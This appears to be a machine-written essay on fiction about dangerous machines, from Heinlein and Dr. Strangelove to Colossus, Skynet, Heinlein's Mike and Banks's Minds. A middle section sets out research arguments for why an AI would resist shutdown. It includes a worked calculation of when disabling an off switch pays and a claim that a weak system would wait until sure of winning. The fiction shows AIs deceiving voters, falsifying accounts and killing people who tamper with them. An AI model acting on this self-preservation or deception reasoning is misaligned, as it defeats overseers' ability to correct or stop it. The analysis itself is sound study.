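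DeFries thinks the war proves that Manning was right to hurry, but it can equally count against him. The Eurasian physicists were already close to developing the weapon, but DeFries admits that the attack on Berlin gave them the hint they needed and that the American deadline made them attack. Manning's plan therefore caused much of the danger he wanted to prevent. His best defence is that German scientists were also close, so if the Americans had waited, somebody else might have used it first.

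Manning doesn't trust future American presidents with the dust either. A new Commission of World Safety takes it over, with members who serve for life and swear to preserve the peace of the world instead of the Constitution. Its pilots are to come from every nation and to guard every country except their own. DeFries believes the plan might have worked if Manning had had twenty years, but he gets about six. The President dies in a plane crash in 1951, and his successor orders Manning to resign. Manning tells him to look out of the window, where six of the Commission's bombers are circling over the Capitol, none flown by an American-born pilot. Manning is dictator of the world from then on.

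John W. Campbell, the story's editor, chose its title. According to Panshin's *The Abyss of Wonder*, Campbell told his readers that Heinlein had called it "Foreign Policy". The new title suits the ending better. Manning's rule prevents war for the time being, but nobody can check or remove him, and he has a weak heart and no successor. DeFries, who is dying of radiation poisoning, writes that he doesn't like anyone to have such power, "And neither does Manning." In a foreword some forty years later, Heinlein wrote that the solution was still unsatisfactory and the dangers were greater than ever.

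Bostrom's definition of existential risk makes Manning's solution look even worse, because he may have exchanged a disaster that people could recover from for one that they couldn't. Manning predicts that an unchecked dust war would kill about three-quarters of humanity and reduce the rest to village life. That would be worse than any horror in history, but the survivors might rebuild. A world police force that nobody can overthrow, and that a worse man inherits, is close to the totalitarian regime in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's example.

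History has so far gone better than Manning expected. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and other states followed, but none of them has used one in war, even though no dictator keeps the peace. One reason is that real bombs need enormous factories, so few states can make them. Another common explanation is fear of retaliation. Manning knew that a dust attack would be suicidal, but he thought some small, power-hungry group would attack anyway. If he was wrong about that, nations can live with such weapons without a dictator, as long as they fear retaliation enough.

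### The doomsday machine

*Dr. Strangelove* (1964), a comedy that Kubrick wrote with Terry Southern and Peter George, is about a machine that makes this fear as strong as possible. Jack Ripper, an American general who believes that fluoridated water is a communist plot, orders his bombers to attack the Soviet Union. President Muffley telephones the Soviet premier and offers to help shoot them down. The Soviet ambassador then reveals that his country has a doomsday machine, a set of huge hydrogen bombs in jackets of "cobalt thorium G". Their fallout would leave the Earth's surface as dead as the Moon within ten months. Computers will set off the bombs if the country is attacked or if anyone tries to disarm them.

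In *Dr. Strangelove*, President Muffley can't understand why the Soviet government would build a doomsday machine that nobody can stop. Strangelove, his weapons adviser, tells him that the machine is meant to be unstoppable. When a government threatens to destroy the world if it is attacked, its enemy may not believe the threat. Carrying it out after an attack would gain nothing and would kill the government's own surviving citizens, so a sane leader would hold back. The Soviet government makes its threat believable by building a computer that fires automatically, which leaves its leaders no way to change their minds.

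The enemy also has to know about the machine. Lindley (2009), a political scientist who uses the film to teach deterrence, treats this as a general condition, since people can't fear a threat they haven't heard. The Soviet leaders were waiting until the following Monday to announce the machine because the premier loves surprises. Until then, it deters nobody and makes every accident more dangerous.

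An announcement might well have stopped Ripper. He expects the President, with bombers already on their way, to see no choice but to send the rest and win, which he could not have hoped for if he had known about the machine. But publicity deters only people who are deciding whether to attack. Ripper's deputy later works out the recall code, and every surviving bomber turns back except one, whose radio a missile has wrecked. Muffley tells the premier which two targets that crew may be heading for, but the plane is leaking fuel, so the crew choose a nearer one, where nobody is waiting for them. Both governments are trying to prevent the attack by the time the bomb falls, but the machine still responds to the explosion because its makers built it to operate regardless of what governments want.

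Ellsberg, who worked with Herman Kahn at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the air force, reports in *Omnicide* that Kubrick took the doomsday machine and its name from Kahn after the two had discussed it. *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*, a 2014 magazine extract from Kahn's book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), describes an imaginary device that would cost perhaps $10 billion. Its owners would bury it thousands of feet underground and connect it to a computer with sensors all over the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on American soil, the device would destroy all human life.

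Kahn brought up the machine to reject it, though many people remember him as its advocate because of the film. According to the Hudson Institute, which he later founded, he wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents and controllable. The machine meets the first four criteria very well, but a single failure would kill everyone, and nobody could intervene. He thought that giving people the final decision would not make it acceptable either. A few individuals would then have the power of life and death over the world, as Manning's Commission did, and he thought no country would pay billions for that.

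Kahn also imagined an extended version, which he called the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine. Its computer would follow world affairs and blow up the world if the Soviet Union broke any law on a list written by the Americans. The Soviet Union would then build one too, with its own list. He expected the two lists to clash at once, because each would probably begin by forbidding the other side to build a doomsday machine.

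A calculation with invented probabilities can compare the risk of an accident with the gain in deterrence. Suppose that without the machine, the yearly chance of a deliberate nuclear war is 2 per cent, and that such a war would kill a quarter of humanity. The physicist Edward Teller told Ellsberg in 1982 that nuclear weapons could not kill more than that. Suppose also that the machine prevents every deliberate attack, but has a 1 per cent chance each year of going off by accident and killing everyone. If the yearly chance of a disaster is *p*, the chance that it happens at least once in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

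| Period | Chance of a war without the machine | Expected share of humanity killed without it | Chance of an accident with the machine | Expected share of humanity killed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 18% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 50 years | 64% | 16% | 39% | 39% |
| 100 years | 87% | 22% | 63% | 63% |

The machine halves the yearly chance of disaster, yet over fifty years it more than doubles the expected number of deaths. To avoid increasing expected deaths over that period, its chance of an accident would have to be no more than about 0.35 per cent a year, or one in 290. If future generations count, the chance would have to be even lower, because the survivors of an ordinary war could rebuild and have descendants, but the machine would leave no survivors.

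The result depends heavily on how deadly an ordinary war would be. Ellsberg thinks Teller was badly wrong, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight, ruin harvests and starve nearly everyone. If he is right, the two disasters are about equally bad, so only their probabilities matter, and the machine in the example would be an improvement. Ellsberg instead argues that the United States and Russia each already have a doomsday machine, made up of people, missiles, warning systems and plans, and that they should dismantle both. He writes that the chance of these systems destroying civilisation in a conflict or after an electronic warning is unknowable but possibly high, and will never be zero while they exist. Nobody can measure the yearly risk as an insurer measures the risk of fire, because the event has never happened and might happen only once.

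Ellsberg worries most about land-based missiles, which each side keeps ready to launch within minutes of a warning because an attack could destroy them on the ground. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the warning was false and told his superiors so. Kahn's imaginary computer would not have responded to this false alarm, since it waited for bombs to explode, but a computer that launched on a warning might have, with no officer to stop it.

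### Colossus and the missing off switch

*Colossus* (1966), a novel by D. F. Jones, a Royal Navy commander in the Second World War, is about a computer that does more than follow one rule. In the novel and the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the American government gives the computer control of its nuclear missiles. The computer's designer, Charles Forbin, has doubts, but the President is glad to be rid of the responsibility. In the film, the President tells the public that Colossus feels no fear, hatred or envy, and so can't start a war in a fit of temper.

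The makers of Colossus deliberately leave out an off switch. They seal the computer inside a mountain with its own power supply and surround it with radiation that would kill anyone who tried to get in. Their reasoning is much like Dr Strangelove's. A spy might use a switch, an enemy might bribe or threaten whoever guarded it, or a frightened president might use it at the wrong moment. They are so worried about the Soviet Union disabling Colossus that they make no provision for needing to do it themselves.

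Almost at once, Colossus announces that there is another system like it, a Soviet computer called Guardian, and asks for a connection. The two machines start with simple arithmetic, go on to mathematics that no human knows, and then invent a language nobody else can read. When the alarmed governments cut the link, each machine launches a missile at the other's country. The governments restore the connection, and Colossus shoots down the missile heading for America, but the other missile destroys a Soviet oil complex and the town beside it.

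From then on the machines act as one and give the orders. Colossus watches Forbin day and night, so he pretends a colleague is his lover to give them time alone to plot. When technicians try to overload the computer, it has them shot. Military engineers secretly start replacing the missiles' working parts with dummies. Colossus notices, lets them carry on for a time, and then detonates warheads in their silos as punishment. It tells the world it will prevent war, as its makers intended, and then end famine and disease. It expects people to love it in time. Forbin says he never will, and the film ends there.

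Colossus resembles Kahn's Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine, except that it writes the list of forbidden acts itself. Its threats are also more credible, because it can destroy one town and then wait for an answer. Nobody would believe that a machine that can only destroy the world would do so over a small offence. Colossus and its Soviet counterpart avoid the clash of laws that Kahn foresaw, because they join forces against the governments that built them.

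Colossus also does what Manning was trying to do, which is to enforce world peace by threat. Unlike Manning, it has no weak heart and needs no successor. This removes the practical weakness of Heinlein's solution but makes the moral weakness worse, because people can at least hope to outlive a human dictator. If Colossus keeps its promises, its rule might bring much of what existential reward means, but humanity would lose control completely and permanently. Nobody will be able to correct Colossus if it breaks those promises or has misjudged what people need.

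### Skynet and the question of fate

In *The Terminator* (1984), Kyle Reese, a soldier from 2029, tells Sarah Connor that the military connected a defence computer to everything and trusted it to run everything. The computer became intelligent, saw all people as a threat, not just those on the other side, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them.

*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) gives a fuller account. Miles Dyson, an engineer at Cyberdyne, designs a revolutionary processor. The air force puts Cyberdyne's computers into its stealth bombers, which then fly without crews and have a perfect record. Congress funds Skynet, a computer to run the country's strategic defence. On 4 August 1997 the military switches it on and removes human decisions from the system. Skynet learns at a geometric rate and becomes self-aware on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet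 responds by launching American missiles at Russia, because it knows that Russia's counterattack will kill its enemies in America, and three billion people die in the war.

Only the last of the human decisions in this account is stupid. The military hands over control because the machines have performed well, whereas in *WarGames* (1983) it does so because its missile officers have performed poorly. But a perfect record in flying bombers doesn't show how a system will behave when its operators try to switch it off, since they have never had a reason to try. By launching the missiles, Skynet also turns deterrence against the people who relied on it. Each country had arranged to destroy the other if attacked, so Skynet can set off both arsenals by controlling only one.

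The films differ on whether people can prevent the war. In *Terminator 2*, Sarah, her son John and a reprogrammed Terminator persuade Dyson to help them destroy his work, and he dies doing it. The Terminator, a machine that looks like a man, has itself lowered into molten steel so that nobody can copy its processor. The characters repeat that there is no fate except what people make. The film ends with the future unknown and some reason for hope.

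In *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), another Terminator tells John that the war is inevitable and that he has only postponed it. A computer virus is spreading through civilian and military networks, and the military connects Skynet to those networks to remove the virus, which turns out to be Skynet itself. John reaches the mountain bunker where he hopes to shut Skynet down and finds only an old fallout shelter. Skynet has no central computer to blow up, because it is software running on machines all over the world.

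*Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019) ignores the third film and its sequels. In this version Sarah prevented Skynet, and a soldier from 2042 has never heard of it. The soldier comes from a war against Legion, a different system that people built for cyberwarfare. Like Skynet, Legion sends humanlike killers back through time, but it hunts different people.

These changes in the story imply different theories of how dangerous technology arises. *Terminator 2* makes everything depend on one inventor and one processor, so stopping him is enough to prevent the war. *Terminator 3* treats the war as something people can delay but not prevent, and gives little reason why. *Dark Fate* offers a better explanation, which is that armies seeking an advantage will keep building such systems whoever invents the first. Manning said much the same about the dust. This theory is more hopeful than it looks, because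 rivals can sometimes agree not to build a weapon. The filmmakers also had a commercial reason to abandon the 1991 ending, since a sequel would have no story if the war never came.

### Why a machine might resist shutdown

In *Terminator 2* the war begins when people try to switch Skynet off. Some computer scientists and philosophers also expect trouble when people try to switch off an AI, for reasons that have nothing to do with self-awareness. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its designers took special care. A robot can't win games while it is off, just as HAL could not carry out his mission if the crew disconnected him. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, makes the same point about a robot that has to fetch coffee. Bostrom uses the term "instrumental convergence" for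 the idea that systems with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on and gathering resources.

The argument applies to a system that compares possible actions by how well each is likely to serve its goal. Suppose such a system will achieve 100 units of its goal if it keeps running, and nothing if people switch it off. If there is a 30 per cent chance that they will, it will achieve 70 units on average by leaving the switch alone. If it can disable the switch by giving up 5 units, it will achieve 95, so it disables the switch. But if the attempt will fail half the time, and people will certainly switch the system off when it fails, trying will achieve less than 50 units on average, so the system leaves the switch alone. A weak system can therefore leave the switch alone when a strong one with the same goal would disable it, so the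 weak system's good behaviour is poor evidence of how the strong one will behave.

"Almost any goal" allows exceptions. A system whose only goal is to finish a short task may gain little from running longer. Designers might also give a system a reason to accept shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, studies a robot designed to serve its owner's preferences but uncertain what they are. Suppose its plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to the owner, who knows which. Going ahead and giving up are both worth 0 on average. If the robot lets the owner decide, the owner will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, for an average of 5, so the robot has a reason to keep the switch working. That reason disappears if the robot becomes certain that its plan is good, and weakens if the owner often makes mistakes.

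Simply rewarding a system for accepting shutdown has a different drawback. Nate Soares and colleagues pointed out in *Corrigibility* (2015) that if the reward is too large, the system may try to get people to press the shutdown button. So the argument gives a reason to expect resistance from a machine that plans ahead, is sure of its goal and can win, unless its makers have found a way round the problem. It doesn't prove that every capable machine will fight its operators.

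Skynet in *Terminator 2* fits that description well. Its operators are about to switch it off, it controls the means to stop them, and nobody has given it a reason to defer to them. The argument also explains why Colossus punishes people who tamper with its missiles, and it supports one reading of HAL. The argument fits Reese's account in the 1984 film less closely, since he mentions no attempt to switch the machine off. Still, a system might see people in general as a threat if any of them could later disable it or build a rival.

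A system that resists shutdown to achieve its goal has no reason to hate people, as Skynet is often said to, or to make them suffer, and it would ignore them once they could no longer interfere. It also need not try to kill everyone. A machine that depends on people to run power stations and repair its equipment would harm itself by doing so. Colossus keeps humanity alive and obedient, which serves its purpose at least as well. Extermination makes sense only if the machine can manage without people and judges that leaving them alive is riskier than attacking them.

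The humanoid soldiers have even less to do with the argument. In the films, Terminators look human so that they can get into the survivors' shelters. That makes sense for a spy, but it doesn't explain why Skynet also uses human-shaped skeletons in open battle, where aircraft or poison would kill people more easily. The filmmakers needed a part for an actor, and audiences find a man who keeps walking towards them more frightening than a failed harvest.

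The long war is harder to judge. Skynet destroys most of civilisation and fights the survivors for decades. By 2029 it is losing, so it sends a Terminator back to kill John's mother before he is born. A superintelligence would probably not attack in a way that left its enemies able to win. But Skynet is less than a month old in *Terminator 2*, and its operators give it no time to prepare. A machine in that position might have to act before it was ready, as the Eurasian Union did in Heinlein's story, and people might beat it. With more time and better judgement, it would follow the calculation's best strategy for a weak system and leave the switch alone until it was sure of winning, and until then its operators would see only a computer with a perfect record.

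## What would it be like to have a superior machine on our side?

One of the heroes of *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (Heinlein, 1966) is a computer that runs the air supply and telephones for the Lunar Authority. It has been conscious for about a year, but the Authority's technicians see only a computer that does its job, apart from an occasional fault. Unlike Colossus, which imposes peace on people who never asked for it, this computer joins a revolt that people started and helps them overthrow the Authority. In the Culture novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks, machines far cleverer than people look after trillions of people, most of whom like it.

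### A computer that wants company

By 2075 the Moon is a penal colony of about three million people. Most have served their sentences or were born there, but low gravity has changed their bodies so much that they can't return to live on Earth. They grow grain, which the Lunar Authority buys cheaply and throws to Earth with a catapult about a hundred kilometres long.

A computer aims the catapult. This takes less than one per cent of its time, so the Authority keeps adding hardware and giving it other jobs, until it also runs the phones, the payroll, and the air and water of several underground cities. By its third year it has one and a half times as many components as a human brain has neurons, by Heinlein's count, and it becomes self-aware, which nobody intended. It grows because people plug in more hardware, whereas in Good's intelligence explosion machines design better machines. Heinlein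 counts ten billion neurons, far below the modern estimate of about 86 billion, and his narrator later admits that the idea of a critical number was only a hypothesis.

That narrator is Mannie, a freelance repairman, who names the computer Mike after Sherlock Holmes's brother Mycroft. Everyone else types programs into Mike, and only Mannie talks to him. When the story opens, Mike has, as a joke, issued a janitor a pay cheque for ten million billion dollars too much. Mannie realizes that a later joke might leave the oxygen out of the air. He offers to tell Mike which of his jokes are funny, on condition that neither plays a joke without the other's consent, and Mike agrees. Nobody in the novel has a better control on Mike than this agreement, which works only because he wants an audience.

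Mannie introduces Mike to Wyoming Knott, a revolutionary from another city, and to Bernardo de la Paz, an elderly teacher known as the Professor. The Professor asks why a machine that is disloyal to its owners should be loyal to the three of them. Mannie can only say that he has a feeling about it, and that he and Mike treat each other well. He doesn't think Mike cares about human freedom. To Mike, the revolution is a game that brings him friends and lets him show off.

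### What Mike does for the revolution

The conspirators ask Mike for their chances. He already expects food riots in seven years and cannibalism about two years later if nothing changes, because every load of grain carries away water and organic matter that never come back. He spends thirteen and a half minutes calculating the odds of winning independence in time, and apologises because they are only one in seven. The others cheer, since they had feared much worse. Mike says the odds would have been far lower without him, and according to a Cato Institute essay on the novel, rebellion becomes possible only when Mannie finds that Mike is self-aware. As Mike had warned Mannie, the odds get worse before they improve, falling to about one in a hundred and then recovering to one in five.

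Conspirators usually organise in small cells so that a captured member can betray only a few others, but this slows messages between cells. Mike removes the delay. He gives each recruit a false name and a private number that reaches only him, and he can connect any two members without revealing who they are. Each member has three others below, so the eighth level alone would hold 3⁷, or 2,187, people. Only Mike knows who they all are. Mannie sums up the security policy as trusting only Mike, and trusting him with everything.

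The movement needs a leader, so they invent one called Adam Selene, and Mike plays him. They agree on his age, his family and his wavy grey hair. Mike adds breathing and the sound of running water to his phone calls, and eventually creates a face for video. One police spy is convinced he talked to Selene between the acts of *Hamlet*. Mike also pays for the revolution by falsifying the accounts he keeps for banks and companies. The auditors don't notice, because they assume the machine keeping the books is honest.

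Mike's weapon is rock, thrown from the Moon by a catapult. A load needs a speed of about 2.5 kilometres a second to leave the Moon, but it reaches Earth at about 11. Kinetic energy is ½*mv*², where *m* is mass and *v* is speed, so the rock lands with (11 ÷ 2.5)², or about nineteen, times the energy that the catapult gave it, and Earth's gravity supplies the difference. A hundred tonnes of rock lands with about six trillion joules, the energy of 1,500 tonnes of TNT, which Mike rounds up to nearly 2,000.

 

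Earth invades in October 2076, three centuries after the American Declaration of Independence, and the colonists kill or capture the whole force. Mike answers by bombarding Earth with rocks. The colonists broadcast the exact places and times of the strikes up to three days ahead, and Mike aims mostly at deserts, mountains and water. At the announced second, twelve points of light appear over North America in a perfect grid. A television comedian had gone to stand on what he said was one of the targets, and Mannie doesn't recall hearing from him again. The colonists can't win a long war, but rocks cost far less than the missiles that might stop them, and the colonists hope that Earth will give up before it learns how few rocks they have left.

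### A revolution for liberty, run in secret

While Mannie and the Professor are away on Earth, Mike and Wyoming hold an election. Voters tell bank clerks their choices, and the clerks enter them into the banks' computers. Eighty-six per cent of the conspirators' candidates win, which Mike says is about what he expected. Mannie remembers the janitor's cheque and wonders whether his own seven thousand votes were really seven hundred, or just his family and friends. He concludes without proof that Mike fixed the result, but he keeps quiet because the new Congress suits him.

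Mike also deceives his own side in other ways. When the troops land, he can't reach Mannie, so he gives the first orders in Mannie's voice. One order goes to Greg, a member of Mannie's group marriage, who sends the family his love. Mike replies, with a catch in the voice, that he loves Greg too. Mannie hears the recording afterwards and is proud of him. At an earlier meeting, Mannie can't tell whether the plan they have just agreed to is the Professor's or one Mike has led them to think was their own.

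The colonists win their freedom under a leader who doesn't exist, through a Congress they may not have elected. Mike admits that enough voltage or a hammer would kill him, but only three people know there is anyone to stop, and they would also be breaking the machine that supplies the cities' air. Before the invasion, Mannie arranges standby controls so that the cities could manage without Mike, and Mike designs them. The Professor believes that only individuals, never states, can be responsible, and he warns Congress to distrust every power it gives a government. By his own standard, the voters should have known which individual was governing them.

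His best defence is that, if the forecast of famine is right, an honest campaign would have failed and millions might have starved. But the forecast comes from Mike, who gains friends from the revolution, and nobody else can check it. The Professor had already argued that the exports were draining the Moon, so Mike isn't the only source for the danger, but he is for the seven-year deadline. Years later Mannie is no longer sure. He asks, "Are food riots too high a price to pay to let people be?" and says he doesn't know.

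### Why does Mike fall silent?

Mannie fights the end of the war without Mike. He and a small crew are cut off at a second, hidden catapult, where they aim rocks with a borrowed bank computer that can't hold a conversation. They have five rocks left when Earth's governments start to recognize the colony. Mannie goes home and dials Mike's number, but nobody answers. Mike's computer still answers typed questions, but it never speaks to him again.

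The last bombing cut off many of Mike's outlying parts, which may have left him with too few components to be conscious. But technicians have long since repaired him, and he hasn't woken up. Mannie also wonders whether the standby controls killed him by spreading his work among other machines, or whether he is hiding in terror, which seems unlike him. Heinlein leaves the question open, though characters set out to recover Mike in a much later novel, *The Cat Who Walks Through Walls* (1985).

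Mike's silence spares the colonists a problem that would have grown after their victory. If he had stayed awake, he could have overridden any later vote, and his three friends would have had to decide whether to tell anyone about him. Instead, the colonists pass the kind of rules that Mannie and the Professor hated, which is fair evidence that nobody is managing them any more. Heinlein therefore never has to show what living with Mike in peacetime would be like.

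### Life in the Culture

Banks shows what this would be like in his Culture novels. He told Jude Roberts in 2010 that he had begun to imagine the Culture by the 1970s, and the first novel, *Consider Phlebas*, appeared in 1987. *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) describes how the society works. A friend posted the essay for him on Usenet, an early system of internet discussion groups.

The Culture is a post-scarcity society about nine thousand years old, with some thirty trillion people descended from seven or eight humanlike species. Machines too simple to be conscious do the manufacturing, so nobody exploits people or thinking machines, and human work is a kind of hobby. The Culture has no money or laws. People live for three and a half to four centuries, can switch off pain, and have glands that release drugs when they want them. They can also change sex over about a year.

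Most of the Culture's people live on Orbitals, rings about three million kilometres across that spin to imitate gravity. Banks calculates that the matter in one planet like Earth would make 1,500 of them, each with twenty times Earth's surface and room for perhaps 50 billion people. Together they would hold 75 trillion people, more than twice the Culture's population. He concedes that no real material may be strong enough. Still, the figures show how large an existential reward could be, and how much humanity might lose by never pursuing it.

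People in the Culture fill their days with games, parties, sport, love affairs, travel and study. Up to a tenth of them may be travelling in space at any time. Anyone who wants to supervise a factory can, and the Culture adjusts the amount of supervision to the number of volunteers. Banks thought this mattered because people hate feeling useless as much as they hate feeling exploited. He also expected some of people's pleasures to expose injustice. If life is better for one sex, more people will change to it, and everyone will see the imbalance. If most people spend their time drugged, something must be wrong with ordinary life.

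The Culture lets people take risks, refuse treatment and choose when to die. Williamson's humanoids would forbid much of this because they have orders to keep people safe. The Culture forces nothing on people unless they are violent. If someone commits murder, a machine follows him for the rest of his life to make sure he doesn't kill again.

### What restrains the Minds

The most powerful machines are the Minds, which run the starships and most of the Orbitals. A large ship can do anything a whole planet can, and it doesn't need its human crew. Several things limit what a Mind will do with this power.

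In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, other AIs design each Mind to want to live, to be curious and to enjoy its own thoughts. A few Minds turn out badly, and the Culture offers them a redesign, a smaller role or a restricted exile.

Reputation matters as well. A person who behaves badly in the Culture stops getting invitations and finds sarcastic articles about himself on the network. In the novel *Excession* (1996), Minds treat one another similarly. When one ship reads people's minds without permission, the others shun it and call it by an obscene nickname, which hurts the ship but doesn't make it stop.

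Minds also watch other Minds. In *Excession*, a group of Minds secretly tempts a cruel neighbouring species into war to give the Culture a reason to subdue it, and other Minds uncover the plot. This oversight works, though late, and the people whose lives are at stake have almost no part in it.

Finally, anyone can leave the Culture. Banks argued that this freedom comes from living in space. A state can surround a rebellious town, but a self-sufficient ship or habitat can move away, and destroying it would also destroy whatever made it worth ruling. When the Culture voted on whether to fight the Idirans, a religious empire, each ship and habitat voted separately. Those that opposed the war declared themselves neutral, and many never rejoined. Leaving is harder for an individual, who must give up the Culture's technology. The Culture's agents also supervise where he goes and may interfere.

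Anyone can propose a ballot on anything, and each human and machine has one vote. But a Hub, the machine at the centre of an Orbital, usually carries out the result. On ships, Banks says, the most arrogant Minds "at least pretend to listen" to their guests.

### Free people or well-kept pets?

*The Revolutionary Optimism of Iain M. Banks' Culture Novels* (2017) reflects the admirers' view in its title. They see a society where people have no unmet material needs, no bosses and no police, and can do nearly anything that doesn't hurt someone else. Horza, the main character of *Consider Phlebas*, fights for the Idirans against the Culture because he distrusts a society run by machines, but Bella Caledonia's *Iain Banks & The Culture* (2011) suggests that he gradually realises he has been on the wrong side.

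The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* is more doubtful. It describes the Culture as liberalism on the largest possible scale, but finds "dark places and puzzles" in it and argues that understanding the Culture's limits requires understanding the Minds, who govern the worlds where people live. Critics can also quote Banks himself, who wrote that humans aboard a starship rank "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

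*The Player of Games* (1988) supports the critics, because the Culture's machines manipulate Gurgeh even though he has every freedom the Culture promises. Gurgeh, a champion game player, is bored, and a small machine tempts him to cheat. It then blackmails him into accepting a mission to a brutal empire that chooses its ruler through a game. His success helps bring down the empire. He learns only afterwards that this was the purpose of the trip, and the reader learns that the blackmailer was working for Special Circumstances, the Culture's secret service.

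The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a gentle master isn't free, because the master could interfere at any time. On this view, the people of the Culture are unfree unless something more than the Minds' goodwill protects them. If freedom means only that nobody actually interferes, they are free, at least when Special Circumstances leaves them alone.

The Minds' goodwill would also have to last. Suppose, for illustration, that they had a 1 per cent chance of turning against people in each century. The chance that they never turned in nine thousand years would be 0.99⁹⁰, or about 40 per cent. The Culture is safer than a world under Colossus, because one bad Mind would face thousands of good ones. But Minds design other Minds, so a flaw could spread through many of them before anyone noticed, and people could not correct it. Humans in the Culture meet the definition of having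 lost control, and did so long ago, but they also received an existential reward.

Weaker societies have a different complaint, which is that the Culture interferes with them. Its Contact section studies them and often intervenes, sometimes through Special Circumstances. In *Look to Windward* (2000), the Culture's attempt to reform a caste society sets off a civil war that kills billions. *Why the Culture Wins* (Heath, 2017) opens with a friend's comparison of the Culture to the street dogs of Thailand, where the descendants of any breed look like all the other dogs within a few generations. If civilisations become like the Culture that easily, it is hard to see why the Culture needs to intervene.

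Banks answered that Contact tries to help other societies develop in their own way, without luring away their best people or turning them into small copies of the Culture. He called the policy fundamentally benign, but added that this is what the Culture would claim. He also wrote that its people would find a life of pure enjoyment slightly empty, and need Contact's good works to feel useful. This is honest, but it weakens his case by giving the Culture a selfish reason to interfere.

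His reply about pets is less direct. He stressed that nothing is compulsory and that both humans and machines know they are lucky to live in the Culture. He didn't claim that humans are the Minds' equals, and he doubted that our species could build such a society, since the people he had invented show no real greed, stupidity or bigotry. His defence is that people can live well without being the most powerful beings in their society. Children and patients often depend on someone's goodwill without being pets, but children grow up and most patients hope to recover, while the people of the Culture will always depend on the Minds.

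### Why would the machines care?

Neither writer shows how a machine came to care about people. Mike has no instincts or upbringing, yet he wakes up lonely, which is a very human feeling. A computer that didn't mind being alone would have had no reason to make friends with Mannie. Mike also sides with the rebels because one of them happened to be kind to him first. If the Warden who runs the colony had liked jokes, Mike might have used the same phones and false voices to keep the colonists in prison.

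Banks faced the problem more openly, allowing that real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with people. But he argued that they could well agree to help, and that their designers might be able to make this more likely. He also argued that they would not fill the universe with copies of themselves, as a self-replicating machine might, because a universe that was the same everywhere would be boring.

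This works for a machine that already enjoys variety. Bostrom's machine turns the solar system into a calculator to pursue a calculation, and has no use for fun. Curiosity doesn't guarantee kindness, since a curious Mind might learn more from experimenting on people than from giving them parks. The Minds are curious and kind because other AIs designed them that way, and those AIs had designers too. People must have built the first ones and got them right. Banks says the Culture's early history was more troubled than its later manner suggests, and that the story is too complicated to tell.

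## Can a human author describe a mind greater than any human's?

Banks's Minds are supposed to be far cleverer than any person, but their messages to one another in *Excession* sound like the work of witty, well-read people because Banks was such a person himself. Vernor Vinge, an American novelist who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, doubted that any writer could do much better. He argued that nobody can foresee what a much greater mind would do, so a writer has no basis for describing the world after such a mind is created.

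### An opaque wall

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He built on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and called the result the Singularity, a point at which people must discard their old models of the world. He thought science fiction writers had felt its effects first because they try to work out in detail what technology will do. More and more of them had run into "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now even an empire of a few planets seemed to be beyond what they could foresee.

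Vinge had run into this problem himself in the 1960s. His early story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee whose intelligence a computer raises to a human level. He never wrote the important sequel, about the first human to get the same treatment, but he did send something similar to Campbell, the editor who had renamed Heinlein's *Solution Unsatisfactory*. *Vinge law* reproduces a passage in which Vinge recalls that Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers should keep their supermen offstage, or show them as children, in disguise, or senile.

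*Vinge law* uses chess to explain the difficulty. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play just as well by making those moves. People who can't predict its moves can still be confident that it will beat them. A novelist can likewise decide that a superintelligence gets its way, but most of a novel is about how that happens.

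A writer can use tricks to make a character look quicker than the writer, such as spending months on a puzzle that the character solves in seconds, planting a useful tool several chapters before the character needs it, or deciding that a doubtful plan works. Vinge called a humanlike mind that runs very fast "weakly superhuman", and he thought most speculation about superintelligence stopped there. He expected a strongly superhuman mind to be profoundly different. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years of dog time, would ever arrive at a human insight.

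In the Lightspeed interview *Vernor Vinge*, he also imagined a time machine bringing Mark Twain to the present. Somebody could explain the modern world to Twain in a day or two, and he would probably enjoy it, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. Vinge thought that people facing a superintelligence would be in the goldfish's position, unable to understand its world even if it tried to explain.

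### Keeping the superior minds far away

Writers who accept this need a reason why the future in their stories can still be understood. The historical dictionary entry *Singularity* quotes a 1983 magazine article in which Vinge wrote that a story set more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between to hold back progress.

In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) he used a less violent plot device: he divided the galaxy into zones with different physical laws. In the Unthinking Depths, around the centre, even human-level intelligence is impossible. Earth lies in the Slow Zone, where people can think but true artificial intelligence can't exist and nothing travels faster than light. Both are possible further out, in the Beyond, which has the traders and warring fleets of traditional space adventure. The superintelligences, called Powers, live in the Transcend at the galaxy's outer edge. A civilisation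 that reaches the Singularity moves there, and nobody in the Beyond understands what it does afterwards.

Human researchers at the near edge of the Transcend open an ancient archive and wake a hostile Power, the Blight, which spreads through the Beyond and takes over whole civilisations. After the opening pages, readers know it mainly through refugees, rumours on a galactic network, and what happens to the worlds it reaches. Another Power, Old One, rebuilds a dead man called Pham Nuwen as its agent, which gives the other characters somebody to talk to. Pham sets off a Countermeasure that pushes the Slow Zone outwards by thousands of light years. This destroys the Blight but also kills trillions of people whose civilisations relied on technology that no longer works.

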